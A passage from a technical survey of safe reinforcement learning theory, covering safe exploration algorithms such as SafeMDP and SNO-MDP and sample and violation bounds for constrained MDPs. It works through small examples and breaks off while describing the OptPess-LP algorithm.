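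Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can handle every case unless P = NP. Their proof encodes the 3SAT problem as a robot's route home. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause such as "x or not-y or z" needs at least one true term. Each clause becomes a row of three parallel rooms, and the robot can leave a room only if the corresponding term is true. The robot must cross every row to get home. Under its model, all assignments are equally likely, so its chance of getting home is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

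Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The learner plans in the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition, and they prove that the resulting forecast never exceeds the true probability of return. For the door, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per push. The expected number of pushes in the averaged model is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the forecast is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while the true probability is 0.8. The forecast risk of 0.4 is twice the true risk of 0.2, and Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid worlds.

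In their simulation of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, the safety constraint improved exploration, measured by how much a rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map in 15,000 steps. The reduction was 7,680 at p = 0.98 and 35,975 at p = 0.70. A rover without the constraint soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy by only 3,214.

Under this method getting stranded is improbable, provided the belief is right. However, Moldovan and Abbeel don't bound how long exploration takes.

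### Safe, reachable and returnable

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against defining safety by a list of safe states. If every crossing of an icy patch carries a small risk of a fatal slide, one crossing may be acceptable and a thousand may not, even though the state and action are the same each time. This objection doesn't apply if the dynamics are deterministic, because a move that is safe once is then always safe.

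Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) study this deterministic case in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the exact result of each action but not the safety function g, which could be the margin by which a slope stays below the rover's limit. We can shift g so that a state s is safe if g(s) ≥ 0. SafeMDP can take noisy measurements of g in the states it visits, and it uses a Gaussian process to compute an interval for g(s) in every state.

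SafeMDP must start in a known set W₀ of states that are safe and connected to one another. It must also know a Lipschitz constant L for g, so that g changes by at most L·d(s, s′) between two states at distance d(s, s′). Without some such regularity, the learner could not use a measurement in one state to infer whether the next is safe, so it could never justify leaving W₀.

Now suppose the learner has a set W of safe states and knows g there to within ε. It can add a state only if the state passes three tests:

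- **Safe:** for some s′ in W, g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ 0.
- **Reachable:** the state is in W already, or one action leads to it from a state in W.
- **Returnable:** from the state, some path leads back to W through states that pass the safety test.

Let R_ε(W) be the set of states that pass all three. Applying R_ε repeatedly to W₀ eventually stops adding states, and we call the final set R̄_ε(W₀). This is the most that any algorithm with these assumptions and this accuracy can certify. With ε = 0 it becomes R̄₀(W₀), the set for a learner whose estimate of g is exact everywhere it has visited.

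The real learner has an interval from l(s) to u(s) instead of the exact value g(s). It uses the lower end, l, to decide what is safe and the upper end, u, to decide where to measure. A state s in the current set is an *expander* if a value of u(s) there would certify a new state as safe. SafeMDP takes the shortest path inside the safe set to the expander with the widest interval and measures there. It stops when no expanders remain or the widest interval among them is at most ε.

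### A corridor with five cells

Suppose five cells lie in a row, one metre apart, and g changes by at most 1 per metre. The robot starts in cell 1 and can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True g | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Safe? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

After a few measurements in cell 1, the robot's interval there is 1.4 to 1.6. Cell 2 is a metre away, so its value is at least 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. The robot can get there and back in one step each way, so cell 2 joins the set. For cell 3, the same calculation gives 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, which is not enough.

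The robot moves to cell 2 and first obtains an interval of 0.8 to 1.6. The lower end gives −0.2 for cell 3, so the robot may not go there yet. The upper end gives 0.6, so cell 2 is an expander and worth measuring again. Once further measurements narrow the interval to between 1.1 and 1.3, the lower end gives 0.1 and cell 3 is added to the safe set.

In cell 3 the interval narrows to 0.3 to 0.5. Even the upper end gives −0.5 for cell 4. Cells 1 and 2 are too far away to help, so no expanders remain, and SafeMDP stops with cells 1, 2 and 3. Cell 5 is also safe, but SafeMDP cannot establish this even with more data, because the only way there leads through cell 4.

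The return test matters if the corridor has a ledge. If the robot can drop from cell 2 to cell 3 but can't climb back, cell 3 is safe and reachable but fails the return test, so the set stops growing at cells 1 and 2.

The learner may also miss cells that are safe to visit. Suppose cell 4 had a value of 0.2, making the whole corridor safe. The learner would still stop at cell 3, because that cell's value is only 0.4 and the learner needs a value of at least 1 there to certify a neighbour one metre away. "Safely reachable" in SafeMDP's theorem therefore means reachable with a margin. Turchetta and colleagues avoid this requirement in their experiments by reading safety directly from the Gaussian process's interval at the new state, and they use the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders.

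### Why exploration ends

Let n count measurements, and let W_n be the safe set after n of them. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never visits an unsafe state, and at some n₀ ≤ n*

$$\bar R_\varepsilon(W_0)\;\subseteq\;W_{n_0}\;\subseteq\;\bar R_0(W_0),$$

where n* is the smallest integer that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\,\Gamma_{n^*}}\;\ge\;\frac{C\,\big|\bar R_0(W_0)\big|}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})},\qquad \beta_n=2B+300\,\Gamma_n\ln^3(n/\delta).$$

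Here |R̄₀(W₀)| is the number of states in the largest certifiable set, ε is the accuracy required for g, and σ bounds the measurement noise. B and the information gain Γ_n are defined as before, but for g. The intervals extend √β_n predicted standard deviations to each side.

In the corridor, R̄₀ and R̄_ε with ε = 0.1 both contain cells 1 to 3, so the theorem guarantees that the robot finds exactly these cells. With ε = 0.3, the calculation for cell 3 gives 1.2 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.1, so R̄_ε contains only cells 1 and 2. The theorem then allows the robot to stop either before or after adding cell 3.

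The proof that the robot stays safe takes one line. If the intervals are correct, a newly certified state s has some s′ in the old set with

$$0\;\le\;l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\;\le\;g(s')-L\,d(s,s')\;\le\;g(s).$$

Another pigeonhole argument shows that exploration ends. Suppose the safe set stays the same for m measurements. The robot always measures the most uncertain expander, so the widest interval among the expanders shrinks to at most about √(C·β_n·Γ_n/m). After m = C·β_n·Γ_n/ε² measurements, this width is below ε, and the robot has either added a new state or certified everything in R̄_ε(W₀). It can add at most |R̄₀(W₀)| states, because it never certifies a state outside R̄₀(W₀) when its intervals are correct. Multiplying |R̄₀(W₀)| by this value of m gives the bound.

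The bound is finite but very large. For the corridor with ε = 0.1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a prior variance of 1, the right-hand side is 520. Even in the easiest case, where the kernel treats the whole corridor as a single unknown number, n* is about 1.2 trillion measurements to find three cells. Most of this comes from β_n. With β_n fixed at 2, the same formula gives about 7,000.

Turchetta and colleagues use β_n = 2 in their experiments, which aims for safety in each iteration separately, whereas the theorem covers all iterations together. On a 120 m by 70 m map of Martian terrain with one-metre cells, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe move. When they removed the return test, the rover soon got stuck, and when they removed the safety test, it drove over the edge of a crater. A version that measured the most uncertain safe transition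 and ignored expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

Since n counts only measurements, the robot may make many more than n* moves as it walks between them. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, count every time step, and their version of the bound has an extra factor D on the right-hand side. D is the *diameter*, roughly the number of steps between the two states farthest apart, which is 4 in the corridor.

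### When to stop expanding the safe set

SafeMDP maps the safe states without using reward. If the only reward is in cell 2, the measurements that certify cell 3 as safe are wasted.

In 2018, Wachi, Sui and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, added an unknown reward function. Their learner sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones, and solves two planning problems. The optimistic problem treats uncertain states as safe, and the pessimistic one treats them as unsafe. The difference between the two values measures how much the learner might gain by finding out more about safety. The learner chooses its next state by maximizing

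$$\eta\,\hat J+(1-\eta)\,\bar J,\qquad 0\le\eta\le1,$$

where Ĵ is the optimistic value and J̄ the pessimistic one. It chooses only among states already certified as safe, so optimism affects the direction of travel but never permits a risky step.

In 100 simulated runs on a simple grid, this learner earned 77% of the reward possible with full knowledge and explored 7.4% of the grid. SafeMDP earned 70% and explored 10.6%. The theorem shows that, for all but a limited number of steps, the learner's objective comes close to a weighted average of the best optimistic and the best pessimistic value. This doesn't guarantee that the policy is near-optimal in the real environment, because the optimistic value may depend on states that turn out to be unsafe.

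Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, obtains near-optimality by separating learning about safety from learning about reward. It first expands the safe set much as SafeMDP does. It then fixes the set, so uncertainty about safety no longer matters, and learns the reward inside it, using an optimistic estimate of the reward to decide where to go.

The first phase has two stopping tests. One, from SafeMDP, is met once the interval of every expander is narrow. The other, ES² ("Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety"), checks whether a larger safe set could still be useful. It uses an imaginary problem in which the robot can enter every state that might be safe. Uncertain states get the highest reward consistent with the data, and certified states get the lowest. If the best plan from every certified state still leads to a certified state, SNO-MDP stops expanding the safe set.

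Suppose the robot in the corridor has certified cells 1 and 2. The reward per step is at least 0.8 in cell 2, lower in cell 1, and at most 0.7 in every other cell. The best plan is to stay in cell 2, so ES² ends the first phase before the robot has certified cell 3. If the reward in cell 3 might be 0.9, the robot could gain by going there, so the expansion continues.

With high probability, SNO-MDP visits no unsafe state, and for all but n* steps its policy is within

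$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\delta+\frac{1}{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_r\,\alpha_{n^*}\Gamma^r_{n^*}}{n^*}}\right)$$

of the best policy in R̄_ε(W₀). R_max is the largest reward per step, δ is the allowed probability of a safety failure, and C_r, α and Γ^r are the counterparts of C, β and Γ for the reward. The first term doesn't shrink with more data. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05 it is 5·R_max, or 5% of the largest possible value. If ES² triggers after ñ steps, ñ replaces n* throughout. Fewer steps are then exempt from the guarantee, but the square root is larger, so an early stop also weakens the guarantee on reward.

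Like SafeMDP, both papers by Wachi and Sui assume that the dynamics are known and deterministic. They guarantee safety with high probability, but only if the kernel, the Lipschitz constant and the starting set are correct.

### Yes-or-no labels and an emergency stop

In many applications nobody can measure a safety margin, but a human expert can say whether an action was acceptable. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm for this case. SABRE can request yes-or-no safety labels from an expert for pairs of states and actions, and it doesn't require known transitions. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, restricted to actions already known to be safe, to reach states where the existing labels don't settle whether an action is safe, and requests new labels there. If the assumptions hold, SABRE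 never violates safety during training, and only the near-optimality of the final policy is subject to a failure probability. One of these assumptions is that the expert's labels are always correct.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduces MASE, which gives the learner an emergency stop. If the learner can't certify any action as safe in its current state, it stops and the episode restarts. It also receives a penalty for reaching that state, so later policies avoid it. Because the learner can stop, it doesn't need a route home or SafeMDP's test for one. In the version with a full theoretical guarantee, violations are improbable. MASE suits a robot that a person can switch off and carry back to its starting point, but not an aircraft in flight.

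### Hard limits at every step

Research on *instantaneous* constraints, which must hold at every time step, has continued with other kinds of models. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features that describe the states and actions. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) reports and corrects an error in a 2021 proof of sublinear regret for this setting. The original proof applied to *star-convex* sets of actions, in which a straight line of permitted actions connects every action to one central action. The proof is difficult because the set of actions the learner considers safe changes as it learns, and the proof must cover every form the set might take. Obstacles often split the safe actions into separate regions, which are not star-convex, and the 2025 paper addresses such sets too. In both papers,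 violations are improbable and the learner must know some safe actions or policies in advance.

For continuous states, Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analyse a one-dimensional linear system with unknown dynamics, where the state has to stay in a safe region with high probability. The regret grows with the square root of the number of steps. They also prove that if the safety limit affects the best controller, the learner learns faster than without the limit.

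### Violations bounded in total

A learner with no safe starting point can't avoid violations altogether, but it can limit their total. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) measures this total by adding up the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit at each step, so steps below the limit don't offset violations. With S states and K episodes of H steps each, the total violation of the paper's algorithm grows in proportion to √(SKH), up to logarithms and lower-order terms. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve the dependence on S and on the number of steps KH.

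The same work considers *reward-free* exploration, in which the learner explores first and receives the reward function afterwards. Up to logarithms, the number of episodes that suffices is

$$\Big(\frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon}+\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big),$$

and the total violation while exploring again grows with √(SKH).

Xiong and colleagues let the cost depend only on the state, while Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, let it depend on the action too. The mean cost of each decision must be at most a limit τ, so a single outcome can still exceed it. The learner knows neither the costs nor the transitions. An action is safe if its mean cost is at most τ and every state it might lead to has a safe action. This second condition resembles returnability, except that the learner only has to keep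 going safely until the episode ends.

Their algorithm, SVAE, works in the opposite direction from SafeMDP. It starts by treating every action as possibly safe and removes an action only when the data shows that it breaks the limit or leads to a dead end. The learner therefore finds unsafe actions by trying them. With high probability, its total violation is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2,$$

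up to logarithms. Take S = 10, A = 4 and H = 20, and leave out constants and logarithms. After 10,000 episodes this is about 173,000, while the largest possible violation is 200,000, so the bound promises almost nothing. After a million episodes it is about 286,000 out of 20 million, or 1.4%. If every action that breaks the limit does so by at least some fixed margin ξ, the first term becomes SAH/ξ, and the total hardly grows with K.

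Some unsafe actions take much longer to identify than others. Zuo and colleagues show that if an action exceeds the limit by ξ, ruling it out takes about 1/ξ² trials. If the action is harmless itself but leads to a dead end with probability q, the number for the dead end is divided by q. Suppose an action leads to a dead end once in 200 tries, and the only action available there exceeds the limit by 0.1. Ruling out the first action then takes about 100 × 200 = 20,000 trials. Let 𝒞 be the sum of these numbers over all unsafe actions that the learner could meet while following a safe policy. The regret is then at most of order

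$$\sqrt{SAH\cdot\min\{V,\;K\,\mathrm{Var}^*\}}+S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{K,\mathcal C\}}+S^2AH^2 .$$

Var* is the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy, and V is the variance the learner encounters before the first unsafe action of each episode. Safety limits can reduce both. If the limit rules out every action with a random outcome and the rewards aren't random, Var* is zero and the first term disappears.

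Finding out which actions are safe still causes regret. Zuo and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order √(SAH·min{K, 𝒞}), even when every safe policy earns exactly the same reward each time the learner runs it.

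## The first sample counts for constrained problems

The limits in the last section applied to each state or step separately. When a whole episode shares one cost budget, a planner can't work backwards from the last step, but a linear program can handle all the steps at once. In 2020, two groups analyzed how a learner performs when it solves this program with estimated transition probabilities.

### Planning with expected visits

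A policy's *occupancy measure* lists the probability q_h(s, a) that the robot is in state s at step h and takes action a. Adding these up over the steps gives the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. The expected reward and the expected cost are both linear in q, so the planner can search for the best q instead of the best policy:

$$\max_{q\ge 0}\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b,\qquad \sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

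The last condition requires that, at every step after the first, the probability of being in each state equals the probability of arriving there. At the first step, the starting state determines these probabilities. The planner then recovers the policy from q, which takes action a in state s at step h with probability q_h(s, a)/Σ_{a'} q_h(s, a′).

Suppose a robot crosses a hall in two steps, and each half of the hall is either quiet or busy. Driving fast earns 1 per step and driving slowly earns 0.6. In a busy half, the robot causes 0.4 expected bumps if it drives fast and 0.1 if it drives slowly. In a quiet half it causes none. The first half is always quiet. If the robot crosses it fast, it reaches the second half while people may still be leaving a meeting, and finds it busy with probability 0.5. If it crosses slowly, the second half is quiet too. With a limit of 0.1 expected bumps, the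 program's solution is:

| Step | State | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | quiet | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | busy | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The robot always starts fast, and if it then meets a crowd, it drives fast with probability (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. The expected cost is 0.4/6 + 0.1/3 = 0.1, and the expected reward is 1.87. A fast start adds 0.2 reward and 0.05 expected bumps, or 4 reward per bump, while driving fast through a crowd adds only 1.33 reward per bump. The program therefore allocates the budget to the fast start first and the remainder to driving fast through the crowd.

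### Choosing the model together with the policy

A learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities, and inserting them into the program can leave it without a solution. If the owner of the delivery robot had set the limit at 0.05, exactly the corridor's bump rate, an estimate of 0.051 would rule out every policy. The *extended* linear program avoids this by optimizing over transition models as well as policies. It allows any model whose probabilities all lie within their confidence intervals. The true model is among these with high probability, so the best safe policy remains feasible even if the Slater gap is zero.

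With both q and the transition probabilities as unknowns, the program contains their product and is no longer linear. The solution is to treat the product as a single variable, z_h(s, a, s′), the probability of being in s, taking a and moving to s′. If the estimate is P̂ and the interval extends β to each side, the model must satisfy

$$(\hat P-\beta)\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y)\;\le\;z_h(s,a,s')\;\le\;(\hat P+\beta)\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y),$$

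which is linear in z. The program now has S²AH variables instead of SAH. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 8,000 instead of 800. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) had already chosen occupancy measures from a confidence set. The chosen model may be wrong, but the robot can still execute the policy that comes with it.

Suppose the learner knows only that a fast start in the hall leads to a crowd with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The extended program picks 0.4, because fewer crowds mean more reward and less cost. Its policy lets the robot drive fast through half of the crowds, with a predicted cost of 0.1 and a predicted reward of 1.92. In the real hall, this policy has a cost of 0.125 and a reward of 1.90. Its reward is higher than that of the best safe policy because it breaks the cost limit.

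### The price of adding constraints

In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) use the extended program in two algorithms, one for a simulator and one for online learning. They assume known rewards and costs and aim for relaxed feasibility with N constraints at once.

The simulator-based algorithm, Optimistic-GMBL, draws the same number of samples from every state-action pair and solves the program once. The number per pair is

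$$n=\frac{256\,S H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{12(N+2)SAH}{\delta},$$

for ε below (2/9)√(H/S). The total over all pairs grows with S²AH³/ε². One factor of S comes from the number of pairs. The other arises because the bound has to cover every policy at once, and later work removed it.

The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 20 and δ = 0.05, going from one constraint to 100 raises the sample count by about 27%. The same transition model is used to predict all the costs, so each extra constraint only adds another prediction that could fail, and the proof allows each prediction a smaller failure probability. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues conclude that a large number of constraints is no major obstacle to learning. However, the result doesn't cover violations during learning, when a limit that forbids most policies may still be hard to respect.

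For ε = 0.1 and one constraint, the formula gives 27 billion samples per pair. The cruder L1 argument from the simulation lemma, with the planner's budget loosened by 0.05, needs only about 100 million for the same guarantee. Its sample count grows with H⁴ instead of H³, but its constants are so much smaller that the newer formula gives a lower count only for episodes of several thousand steps.

### Why most online episodes are good

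The online algorithm, Online-CRL, updates its model before each episode, solves the extended program and follows the resulting policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy satisfies relaxed feasibility in all but at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N+1}{\delta}\Big)$$

episodes, where the tilde hides further logarithms.

The proof first determines how much data each pair needs. Let w(s, a) be the expected number of visits to a pair in one episode under the current policy. Pairs with w below ε/(4HS) hardly affect the forecast, and the proof reserves ε/4 of the error for all of them together. Every other pair needs at least m·w past visits, where

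$$m=\frac{1280\,S H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,(\log_2\log_2 H)^2\,\log_2^2\!\Big(\frac{8S^2H^2}{\varepsilon}\Big)\ln\frac{4}{\delta_1}$$

and δ₁ is the failure probability allowed for a single confidence interval. A pair that the policy visits often therefore needs more data than one it rarely visits.

The full condition is stricter, because the errors in many barely adequate estimates could add up. The proof groups pairs with similar w. In each group, no pair may have fewer than m·w visits, at most one may have between m·w and 2m·w, at most two between 2m·w and 4m·w, and so on. If an episode meets this condition, the model's predicted reward and cost for the current policy are each within ε of their true values.

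Write J̃ for a forecast in the model that the program chose. The guarantee then follows from

$$J_r(\pi_k)\ge\tilde J_r(\pi_k)-\varepsilon\ge J_r(\pi^*)-\varepsilon,\qquad J_c(\pi_k)\le\tilde J_c(\pi_k)+\varepsilon\le b+\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality in each chain follows from the accuracy of the forecast. The planner could have chosen the true model and the best safe policy π*, so the forecast reward of its choice is at least the reward of π* in the true model. The program also keeps the forecast cost at or below b.

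A pigeonhole argument like the one for E³ bounds the number of episodes that fail the condition. In such an episode, the policy is likely to visit pairs that lack data, and each pair needs only a limited number of visits. With high probability, at most 6·S·A·m·log₂S·log₂(4SH²/ε) episodes fail.

### Constants, and a loop that may never end

For S = 10, A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and one constraint, m is about 50 trillion. A state-action pair that the policy visits once per episode needs m visits before its estimate counts as accurate in the proof. S²AH²/ε² is only 16 million episodes, but with constants and logarithms included, the bound allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ poor episodes, which would take over 20 billion years at one episode per second.

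The algorithms do much better than this in practice. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues tested both on grid worlds with 9 and 25 states, averaging over 25 runs, and both reached the optimal value. Online-CRL did better with fewer samples, probably because it concentrates them on the state-action pairs its policy uses. In one scenario the robot had to avoid a bad state and the cost limit was 0, which leaves a Slater gap of zero, so a method that tightens the limit couldn't be used. These problems are tiny, and the experiments don't show how the required data grows with the number of states.

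The learner also cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop, because whether an episode is good depends on w, the expected number of visits under the true transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Online-CRL's loop ends once every state-action pair has S·m·H visits, or about 10¹⁶ in the example, but no theorem shows that the algorithm ever reaches those counts. If a state is unreachable, or if the planner correctly avoids a high-cost action, the count for that pair stays too low and the loop runs forever.

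A user could instead fix the number of episodes K in advance and, at the end, draw one of the K policies at random as the final policy. If at most E episodes are poor, this policy is poor with probability at most E/K. This bound is informative only if K is greater than E, and the theorem doesn't bound how far the poor episodes exceed the cost limit.

### Adding up regret and violation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, measure the size of the errors instead of counting episodes. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, solves much the same extended program, but also learns the rewards and costs. With high probability, the amounts by which each policy exceeds the limit add up to at most order √(S²AH⁴K) after K episodes, apart from logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K. The same bound holds for the total lost reward.

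For the sizes used above, this leading term is 8,000√K. Even ignoring constant factors, the bound on the average violation per episode falls below 0.1 only after 6.4 billion episodes. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues note that converting the regret bound into a sample count gives S²AH⁴/ε², which is larger than their own count by a factor of H².

Solving the extended program before every episode takes a lot of computation, so Efroni and colleagues analyse a version that needs only an ordinary linear program with SAH variables. It keeps the estimated transitions and subtracts a bonus from the cost of poorly explored pairs. The leading term stays the same, but the fixed term rises from roughly 400,000 to more than 10 billion in the example. Two further algorithms use Lagrange multipliers instead of linear programs, as most practical methods do, but Efroni and colleagues could prove only a weaker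 guarantee for them.

The difference lies in which of two sums the theorem bounds:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-b\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{J_c(\pi_k)-b,\,0\}.$$

In the first sum, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. The bounds for OptCMDP cover the second sum, while the bounds for the Lagrangian methods cover only the first.

### Why penalties oscillate

Lagrangian methods can produce such cancellations by switching between plans. For the delivery robot, the best route changes abruptly from the lobby to the corridor at a penalty of 1.6 per bump. A Lagrangian algorithm raises the penalty when the forecast cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. If it plans the best route for each penalty, it keeps switching between the two routes and never settles on the safe mixture.

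Suppose it takes the lobby in one episode out of five. Over 10,000 episodes, the 2,000 lobby trips exceed the limit by 0.20 each and the 8,000 corridor trips fall short of it by 0.05 each, so the signed violations sum to zero. The signed regret in reward is also zero. The positive violations alone sum to 400, and this total grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A linear program, by contrast, finds the mixture directly and plans within the limit every time, so only model error can cause a violation.

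How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. The switching robot bumps into 1,000 people on average, the same number as a robot that uses the safe mixture every day. The signed sum is the right measure if the limit is on energy and the owner pays a monthly bill, but not if the limit is meant to protect the people in the building during each delivery, because their risk on a lobby day is three times what the owner allowed.

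*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024) showed that the oscillations occur in practice. On a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, the standard Lagrangian algorithms kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran. Changing the learning rate affected the frequency of the oscillations but not their size.

They add two terms to the Lagrangian, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that discourages large multipliers. These terms remove the sharp switch at 1.6, so the policy moves gradually from one route to the other and can settle in between. The positive violations then add up to at most a constant times K^0.93. If the total is V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more, so the share of such episodes goes to zero. But the bound on the average violation shrinks so slowly that halving it takes more than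 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times for a √K bound. In the simulations the regularized algorithm did much better, but with settings chosen by trial. With the settings from the theorem, it needed many episodes to show any benefit.

### Violations that cannot cancel

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a bound of order √K without cancellation, for both reward and cost, but its Lagrangian algorithm is computationally demanding. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) then reached √K, up to logarithmic factors, with an efficient algorithm. For tabular problems, avoiding a linear program therefore no longer means accepting the weaker guarantee.

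Both measures remain in use, and the notation can obscure which one a paper means. Liu and colleagues, whose online bounds appear in a later section, sum the violations over episodes before taking the positive part, so safe episodes still offset unsafe ones. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses both measures. When the constraints follow a fixed distribution, its algorithm's average positive violation shrinks towards zero. When an adversary can change the constraints between episodes, the guarantee covers only the signed sum.

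*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends a Lagrangian method to positive violations by changing the penalty update to accumulate only positive estimated violations. A run of safe episodes therefore can't offset a later unsafe one. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), the regret bound grows with the inverse of the Slater gap, but the bound on positive violations doesn't depend on the gap. When there is little room for safe behaviour, the learner's reward guarantee therefore weakens, but its safety guarantee doesn't.

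Cancellation can also happen between constraints. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) describes a warehouse problem in which a set of policies nearly satisfied the constraints on average, although individual policies violated different ones. Counting only positive violations helps the operator here, because a small average over the set then means that at least one policy has a small violation. The operator can look for that policy and install it instead of a mixture.

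A learner can keep its sum of positive violations small and still have some unsafe episodes, and no algorithm can rule these out without prior knowledge. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves the stronger property that, with high probability, every policy the learner executes, including the first, meets the limit.

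## Staying within the cost budget in every episode

A learner can stay within its cost limit from the first episode only if it has prior knowledge. Most algorithms get this from a *safe baseline*, a policy already known to stay below the limit. The baseline doesn't have to be good at the task. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) notes that many engineering systems already run on such a policy, for example a rule-based driving program.

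Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the limit b on the expected total is 10. The baseline has an expected cost of c₀ = 6, which leaves a margin of ρ = b − c₀ = 4. Checking the baseline's cost takes much less data than finding a better policy without ever exceeding the limit. If 2,400 logged episodes have an average cost of 6, then by Hoeffding's inequality the expected cost is below 6.5 with 95% confidence.

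### An allowance for model error

After n episodes, the learned model forecasts a cost Ĵ_c(π) for each policy π. The learner adds an allowance u_n(π), large enough that with high probability no policy's true cost exceeds its forecast plus its allowance. It may then run any policy that satisfies

$$\hat J_c(\pi)+u_n(\pi)\;\le\;b,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \hat J_c(\pi)\;\le\;b'_n(\pi)=b-u_n(\pi).$$

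The second form is a planning budget that rises towards b as the data accumulates.

For example, suppose every policy has an allowance of 400/√n after n episodes, and the forecasts are exact. After 100 episodes the allowance is 40, so even a policy with zero cost would fail the test. The baseline passes at n = 10,000, when the allowance has fallen to 4. The baseline was already known to be safe, but from this point on the planner's problem is certain to have a solution.

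| Episodes n | Allowance | Planning budget | Largest share of the best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 8 | 1/2 | 11 |
| 160,000 | 1 | 9 | 3/4 | 13 |
| 16,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.975 | 14.8 |

The last two columns assume that the baseline has a reward of 7 and that the best safe policy has a reward of 15 and uses the whole budget of 10. The best policy therefore fails the test at every n, but the learner can follow it with probability q and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost is then 6 + 4q, which stays within the planning budget if q ≤ 1 − u_n/ρ. At the largest allowed q, the learner loses a fraction u_n/ρ of the difference in reward between the two policies.

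Over the first million episodes, the learner loses 80,000 in reward while it runs the baseline and about 1.44 million in the remaining episodes. The total grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes, because the allowance shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the margin quadruples the time on the baseline and doubles the fraction of reward lost at any later n.

In practice, the model may overestimate the baseline's cost by as much as the allowance, so the baseline is certain to pass only once the margin is at least twice the allowance. In the example, that happens at n = 40,000.

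### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues proved that this approach works in tabular problems with unknown transitions, rewards and costs. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a baseline and an upper bound on its expected cost. Before each episode it takes these steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from its records, separately for each step of the episode.
2. For a state-action pair with N visits at that step, it computes the error bound β = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).
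3. It raises the pair's estimated cost by (1 + HS)β. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The HS covers the transitions, because each of the S probabilities may be off by β and each may affect up to H in later costs.
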